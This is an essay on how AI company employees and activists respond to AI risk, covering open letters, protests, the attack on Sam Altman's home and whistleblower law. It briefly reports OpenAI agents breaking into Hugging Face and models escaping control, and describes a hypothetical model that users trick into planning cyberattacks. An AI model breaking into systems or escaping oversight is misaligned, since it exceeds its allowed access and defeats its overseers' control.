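Employees have to find out that they agree before they can act together. Companies keep sensitive projects to small groups, so a researcher who is worried about one model may not know that someone on another team has seen the same fault. Classified contracts make this worse, as Google's April signatories pointed out, because employees who don't know what the military does with Gemini can't organise against it.

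DeepMind's contracts contain a non-disparagement clause that lasts for life. Liguori made it public after resigning, and says that no other frontier AI company has one so restrictive. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that dozens of employees had joined an internal group to discuss the clause. One said that even if it was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Google has said it will ease the terms for new hires, and Steinhorn reports that the company is also considering changes to existing contracts.

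The clause is aimed at public criticism but also discourages private conversation, because people who shouldn't criticise the company may not want to be known as willing to. An open letter with verified but anonymous signatures partly solves this problem, because each signatory has to trust only the organisers and everyone learns how many colleagues agree.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The largest groups were 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

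*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Its signatories thought the world might need to buy time, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates its own development.

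The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. They did not say what the tools would be or when anyone should use them, and made no promise on behalf of their companies.

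The signatories' names drew more attention than their request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. But senior people were heavily over-represented. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

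In the basic model, a clearly harmful letter, with a true value a little above −2, would get roughly 3.3 per cent support if everyone who approved of it signed. That is very unlikely to explain the count here, since many people probably never saw the statement before it came out, and others avoid public letters on principle. Still, the count can't show what most employees think. A short anonymous survey of all 10,000 people at OpenAI would show much more.

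thezvi attributes the number of signatures to careful wording. The organisers separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the result softened the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models escaping from a test or machines replacing humanity, so readers might hear the first while signatories meant the second.

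Soares is right that acting jointly has a cost. Because of the curse, the most worried person in a large group will usually overestimate the danger, but a text that a thousand people can sign contains only what the least worried of them will accept. Some signatories went much further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Gao's colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. An outsider would learn more about the staff's fears from the comments than from the statement, though only 70 people had commented by the first evening.

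### Dissent with the employer's blessing

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. The day after its release, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). He did not say which words the company had suggested or whether it had wanted any removed.

Most signatories at those two companies were therefore not dissenting. They gave up little by signing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI. The content also suited their employers, since the signatories asked nothing of them. The thirteen people behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had directed all their demands at companies, and OpenAI did not help them write it.

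There is little sign that managers pressed people to sign. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the first evening, even though their chief executive had. Nearly a quarter of all signatures were anonymous, which suggests that some people still saw a risk in being named.

At Meta, signing came closer to dissent. On the day Zhao and dozens of colleagues signed, Mark Zuckerberg said rival AI companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

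The unilateralist's curse is no reason to object when an employer agrees with its employees. Bostrom and his co-authors want people to pool their reasons before acting, and employees and executives at rival companies seem to have done so here. They then left the decision to governments. But outsiders can't treat a company's endorsement and its employees' signatures as two independent opinions. Some critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out, and the employees, many of whom hold shares, would gain from such rules too.

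Signing also did not end the disagreements inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, Jasmine Wang and Sofia Liguori all signed, and by December Coxon and Liguori had resigned publicly and OpenAI had dismissed Wang.

### What became of the request

A few members of Congress responded to the petition. Representative Ted Lieu linked it to a bill for an AI "kill switch". On 4 August, Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the signatories and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

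In mid-September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive. Later that month, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

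Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on television that anyone who believed they were building something unsafe could just stop, and did not need the government to force them (凤凰网 (2026), *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

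This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who can delay a model, but not to the thousand or so signatories who can't. Signing alongside their bosses got employees far more attention than they would have had alone, but it also let officials answer them as if they were the company.

Stopping alone is also different from pacing. If one company stops, the most optimistic of the others sets the speed, so the risk falls only by the amount that the company that stopped was adding. Kratsios said the United States should talk to China about avoiding shared risks, which is part of what the signatories wanted, but he did not offer to build anything.

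John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, suggested in a comment beside his signature that AI companies should start designing the tools before the government got involved. They could work on methods for checking one another's training runs without slowing down. An agreement to slow down would be harder, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed, and only the government can remove it.

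## What changes when outsiders take direct action?

People who have never worked at an AI company have only public information about the danger. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than forty years, helped block OpenAI's front door in February 2025. One of her reasons was Sam Altman's public remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

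An outsider's case therefore depends on public argument, which readers can check themselves, whereas they have to take much of what insiders say on trust. But a thousand protesters who have all read the same interview with Geoffrey Hinton provide little more evidence than one would, and the same is true of colleagues who have all read the same file.

Outsiders' actions also differ in how coercive they are. A march or a petition leaves the decision with the people it addresses. Someone who chains a door shut breaks the law without hurting anyone, either to interrupt the work inside or to draw attention to it. People who use violence or sabotage try to win through fear or damage. Activists disagree about whether damaging property counts as violence. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, counts arson but not graffiti, because arson can escalate and hurt people.

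### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. It has local groups in several countries and a separate American organisation led by Holly Elmore. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* commits participants to staying nonviolent, obeying the law and avoiding anything that might damage the movement's reputation. PauseAI also tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy.

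PauseAI mostly holds small protests and lobbies politicians. In August 2025 its British group released a letter in which about sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises on AI safety. Larger crowds have since turned out. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that hundreds of people marched past AI companies' offices in early 2026.

When Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law, "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on developing AI that could surpass people and uses non-violent civil disobedience. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as also hostile to much of the AI safety field. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference to call the chair of Anthropic's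 Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.

PauseAI's rules are a deference norm, and the split shows how little such a norm can do when people can keep acting after they leave the group. Someone dismissed from a company loses access to its files and systems. Elmore could stop Kirchner and Reichstadter from using the PauseAI name, but they could still block a door.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could end humanity and call for AI development to stop. He ended the strike after 30 days without a reply, saying that his body was beginning to shut down. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he had already gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022, and that June spent 28 hours on top of a Washington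 bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office that same month. Trazzi made a smaller demand, asking DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. He ended his fast without that promise.

A year later, in September 2026, Amodei did call on the industry to slow down, but this followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, and no public evidence connects his call to the strike. The curse argument is weak against a hunger strike, because the strike breaks no law and most of the harm falls on the striker. The argument would have been stronger if a striker had died, because the death would have affected everyone in the movement.

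### The blockades and the trial

Stop AI says it blocked an entrance or a road at OpenAI's offices three times in September and October 2024. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of the company's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police offered to let them keep protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain and detained several of them.

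Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn admitted blocking the company's business and went to court to publicise their cause, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. They planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. In November 2025 someone from their defence team tried to make Altman testify by handing him a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a judge threw it out the next month.

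Only Kaufmyn's case reached a jury. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned about the technology, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. According to ynet's Hebrew report *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), the jury was not persuaded that the danger justified breaking the law. Kirchner failed to appear for a hearing, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's offices in December 2025 in apparent breach of a court order, and police jailed him.

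The judge dismissed one of the counts against the Stop AI protester, interference with a business, because of free speech concerns, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Democracy Now! called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against the development of AI.

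The jurors also judged Kaufmyn's reasoning, but only after she had acted. They didn't have to decide how dangerous AI is, because California's necessity defence requires an emergency and the lack of any adequate lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one on the sidewalk. The blockade was also on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it could hardly have prevented a disaster. According to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a California appeal court also rejected the defence in an animal-rights case, but held that jurors should have heard that the defendant sincerely believed the law was on his side.

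Kaufmyn's jail sentence did not deter everyone. Four days before Kaufmyn was due to report to jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police removed them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a fellow member and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon. It warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared. No court has tested these allegations.

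On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege he travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors have overcharged him.

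Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether they had been aiming at him (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). Earlier that week, someone had reportedly fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note reading "no data centers".

Both protest groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledges that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous, but he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

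### One person's tactic, everyone's reputation

Some commentators nevertheless called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist, so thousands of people who had pledged to obey the law had to answer for one person's act. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would also give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

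The unilateralist's curse is worse for a movement than for a company in one respect, because a movement cannot limit, or even count, the people able to act. An AI company can restrict a secret to four employees, but anyone who reads about AI risk can decide that it justifies a crime. Suppose a tactic would seriously harm the cause, with a true value of −3, so that only about one sympathiser in 740 would wrongly favour it. Among a thousand sympathisers, there is still a 74 per cent chance that at least one would favour it.

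If the tactic needs five people, the chance that a thousand sympathisers include enough willing participants is about 1 per cent. A blockade needs several people and public planning, so somebody usually has a chance to object, whereas an arsonist can work alone. That is one reason to take seriously PauseAI's defence of itself, that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint.

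Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, draws the opposite conclusion. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. In the model, such talk would raise everyone's estimate of the benefits of drastic action, and the people with the highest estimates would act first. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people shouldn't conflate campaigns for regulation with violent ones. He pointed out that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored.

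Both mechanisms are plausible, and a handful of incidents can't show which is stronger. If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about his mental health, his case is a poor test of either mechanism or of the curse. Stop AI's response to him kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have cut him off from the people most likely to talk him out of violence.

### What disruption does to public support

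Researchers have tested how the public reacts to disruptive protest, mostly with climate and animal-rights causes. None of the studies below concerned AI.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported the cause itself less. The main reason was that they identified less with the protesters.

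Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. They had a survey under way in Barcelona when street violence broke out, so they could compare people interviewed before and after it. Support for the 15-M movement, which had begun as a protest against austerity, was 12 percentage points lower on average after the violence.

A movement usually contains several groups, though, and a hated group can make the others look reasonable. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They described the same moderate group to everyone but varied the description of a more radical group. Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have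 this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. They surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the British climate group Just Stop Oil repeatedly blocked the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The change was small, and because the study had no control group, other events that month could explain some of it.

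Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. If this flank effect holds for AI, the curse argument against blockades is weaker than it seems. Stop AI would lose supporters by chaining a door, but PauseAI might gain some, so the tactic would mainly harm the people who chose it.

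But the experiments told participants clearly which group had done what. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, overlapping histories and the same central fear, and people have already blamed PauseAI for the acts of someone who belonged to neither group. If the public can't tell the two apart, Feinberg's result is more relevant. Protesters also had less need to shock people by 2026. An NBC News poll that March found that 46 per cent of American voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively.

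Other evidence covers what movements achieve rather than how popular they are. *You can't trust violence* cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which found that 53 per cent of non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. The post concedes that those campaigns sought independence or a change of regime, which is very different from regulating an industry.

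### Is it civil disobedience?

Civil disobedience means more than breaking the law for a good cause. Amnesty International (2024) takes part only in lawbreaking that is public, non-violent, deliberate and meant to advance human rights. Martin Luther King wrote from Birmingham jail in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and be willing to accept the penalty. *The Rebel Agreement* (2019), from the climate group Extinction Rebellion, likewise tells members not to hide from the legal consequences. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the injustice should be substantial and clear, and that people should first have tried lawful appeals in good faith.

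The blockades were clearly open and non-violent. Kirchner announced the February 2025 blockade through a bullhorn, with reporters present. The protesters less clearly accepted punishment, because a necessity defence is a request for acquittal, but King didn't ask anyone to plead guilty. Kaufmyn said before her trial, "I'm willing to accept the consequences," and she continued to organise after the sentence. The day before his arrest in December 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting. Kirchner did not meet this condition, since he missed his hearing and vanished. The attack on Altman's home fails the first condition because it was violent.

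The hardest claim to defend about the blockades is that they were a last resort. Kaufmyn believes there is a credible risk that AI will kill everyone within one to three years, and someone who believes that can't wait for a decade of lobbying. But by February 2025 hardly anyone had tried lobbying on a large scale. The parliamentarians' letter came six months later, and politicians who reacted to Coxon's resignation in 2026 did so within about two days, without a blockade. Someone who finds the danger less certain than Kaufmyn does will also doubt that the injustice is clear in Rawls's sense. Rawls's conditions can't settle that dispute, because it is about the facts of AI risk.

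Kaufmyn has since moved closer to lawful methods. She told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI would now focus on San Francisco's City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A city can't ban AI development by itself, let alone abroad, but its officials, unlike OpenAI's executives, answer to voters.

Rawls set a further condition on civil disobedience. He worried that if many groups with equally good reasons all broke the law at once, respect for the law would collapse, so he suggested that they reach an understanding to limit the total. This is close to the principle of conformity. PauseAI and Stop AI have no such understanding. PauseAI's American branch says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding, so each group decides alone how much disruption the cause can bear.

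## Which channels spare one person the decision?

An employee who learns of a danger at an AI company faces two decisions: whether to raise the alarm, and what anyone should do about the danger. The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one person makes both, as a leaker does. A good reporting channel lets one person raise the alarm and somebody else decide what follows. In the earlier illustration with fifty employees, a competent and independent regulator cut the chance of harm from 68 per cent to under 2 per cent.

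A channel can also combine what several people know. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes workers at Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none of them could show how widespread the problem was. An office that had received all their reports could have shown it. Bostrom and colleagues want people to pool their evidence before acting, and coworkers who can't discuss a secret with one another can still do so by reporting it to the same place.

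Whether a channel spares one person the decision depends on who receives the report, whether that person is independent of the company, and what happens if they do nothing. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who receives the report | Independent of the company? | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel under California's SB 53 | Certain safety staff at the largest developers | Someone the company chooses | No | Directors should still hear of the report within a quarter |
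| California's attorney general | Any employee for a breach of law, certain safety staff for other dangers | State lawyers | Yes | Staff have no clear right to go public |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and contractors | A manager, then a public body | The public body is | Staff have no clear right to go public |
| EU whistleblower rules | Almost anyone who works with the company | The company or an authority | The authority is | The person may go public |
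| OpenAI's policy | All staff, including contractors | The Compliance team | No | Staff may go to the authorities |
| Anthropic's policy | Employees and directors, about one set of safety commitments | A company officer | No | Staff may go to the authorities, as the law allows |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law to the government or a manager. SB 53 made that protection more useful by making some kinds of carelessness about AI illegal. For example, a large developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or ignore its published safety framework. Reports of these breaches are the easiest for an outsider to judge, because an investigator can compare a company's promises with its files.

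SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The code, which FindLaw reproduces, limits this protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that group could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

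The danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. This part of the law therefore does not protect an employee who expects a criminal to direct the model in a cyberattack, however large.

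The attorney general is independent of the companies but may be unable to do much. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Companies send their own incident reports to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. California therefore protects a safety researcher who reports a legal but catastrophic danger, but does not clearly make anyone responsible for stopping it.

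The internal channel has a similar weakness. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This prevents a single manager from suppressing a warning. But a company can release a new model before its directors see the warning, and the law doesn't require them to act on it.

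An employee may submit a report in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists. Someone with an honest but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company worked out who they were and punished them. The law should encourage tentative reports, because they are the easiest for a company to check.

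An employee who qualifies has a strong position in court. According to FindLaw, they need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This would help in cases like Ryan Beiermeister's, where the evidence is in a personnel file. The main deterrent is a lawsuit, because the state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

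Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. The removal matters because companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. It also leaves them off its list of people to whom an employee may safely report, so it would not clearly have covered the conversations with the evaluator METR that came before OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

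The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring show how hard the law is to use. To report their concern to the attorney general as a catastrophic risk, they would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face involved models escaping control, but nobody has reported harm near that size. They would have had a better case if OpenAI's published framework had promised the monitoring they asked for.

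### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers there will rely mainly on the state's older general law, which is broader than SB 53 because it covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without SB 53's threshold of fifty people. Employees must try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered dangers to the public since 2025, but few frontier AI researchers work there. Its new AI law, SB 315, matters more for the outside audits it will require from 2028 than for whistleblowing.

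The European Union has gone furthest. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and contractors as well as employees. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the EU launched a secure tool in late 2025 for reporting concerns under its AI Act.

The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but a company that ignores a grave danger may well be violating the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

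The EU is also the only one of these jurisdictions to state clearly when a person may go to the press. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises the rule in an appendix for European staff. A public disclosure may be protected if the person reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rule gives those who receive a report a deadline, which California does not. But it returns the decision to one person, who must judge whether the official response was appropriate. The rule is unlikely to help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

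### Federal law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. Workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety have their own statutes, and two others cover people who report securities fraud, but AI workers have no statute of their own. Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken a law, while a private employee usually has to connect the danger to an offence.

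Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a 2025 example of an imaginary company whose safety tests show that users can trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find some offence after a disaster, but an employee who confidentially told the government beforehand might have no remedy if the company fired them. In California, the false statement would now probably breach SB 53. The employee would be in a weaker position if the company had said nothing about the results.

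In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who gives managers the first chance to respond, as the principle of conformity recommends, may therefore be less safe than someone who goes straight to the agency. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier.

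Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill most of the gap. It would protect AI workers who tell managers or federal officials about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or about security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. Contracts could not waive these rights. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest proposal so far. The bill would not protect people who go to the press and, according to Bullock and Arnold, probably not those who report highly speculative future harms. The second limit is serious because critics could call many warnings about superintelligence speculative.

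Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That version also covers contractors. In August, Sayidali and her co-authors still described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

A right to complain is worth less if the complaint takes years to resolve. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that the federal agency handling aviation workers' retaliation claims took nearly four years to investigate Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's claim. The paper recommends letting AI whistleblowers take a case to federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided it within 180 days.

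The bill also wouldn't give anyone the power to act on a report about a danger that breaks no law, but other bills might. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department able to block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An employee could then raise a concern with an evaluator who already understood the model and whose agency could stop its release. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months.

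### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Staff and contractors can report to the Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. They can also go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

The policy has a separate process for safety concerns. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance therefore checks how managers reached a decision more than whether they were right.

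OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, it asks staff to remember that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Deferring in this way is reasonable for people who know that the most worried member of a large group is usually too worried. But the company is asking for deference to itself, and while employees can see whether a debate took place, they will find it much harder to tell whether commercial pressure had settled the outcome beforehand.

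AIWI, which had criticised the 2024 version, found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It praised OpenAI for giving the central role to Compliance instead of the legal department, whose duty is to defend the company. It also welcomed deadlines of two business days for acknowledging a report and 30 days for an update. However, the policy lists these deadlines under misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised them when the review has ended.

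AIWI still found several gaps in the policy, including no information about appeals. An employee who thinks Compliance wrongly closed a concern has no stated way to take it directly to the board's committee. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is of the company's executives, or whether directors receive the quarterly reports that California requires. OpenAI may have these safeguards in practice, but an employee who is afraid to report a concern can rely only on the written policy.

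Around the end of 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. AIWI notes that Anthropic does not present the new policy as a complete whistleblowing policy and handles other misconduct under unpublished documents. Under the 2025 version of the scaling policy, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of the company's management, and complaints about that officer could go to the board.

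A report under Anthropic's policy should be easier to settle than one under OpenAI's, because the question is whether the company has kept a written promise. OpenAI's policy also covers dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the promises. Neither company sends reports to anyone independent of it, so both channels work only if the company wants to hear bad news.

### The campaign for published policies

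AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have called on AI companies to publish their internal policies, and then their results, such as how many reports they received, how they resolved them and how many of the people who reported later left. In January 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) credits Google with a code of conduct that lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. One company, which AIWI has not named, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

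AIWI's *AI Companies* found that no frontier AI company published results either. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so asking for them is not unusual. A low number of reports can mean either that little is wrong or that staff are afraid to report. The share of whistleblowers who leave within a year would be more informative and harder to explain away.

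Publishing a policy would at least let staff read it without anyone knowing. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one AI employee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's internal whistleblowing training. AIWI's respondents chose to take part, so they may be more suspicious than their colleagues, but people this wary are the ones companies have to persuade to use a channel.

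### Outside auditors

The White House has told the six companies that signed its September 2026 accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors could be good recipients for employees' concerns, since they would have technical knowledge and access to the company's systems. The accord commits companies to hiring auditors, but that doesn't necessarily mean employees may talk to them freely.

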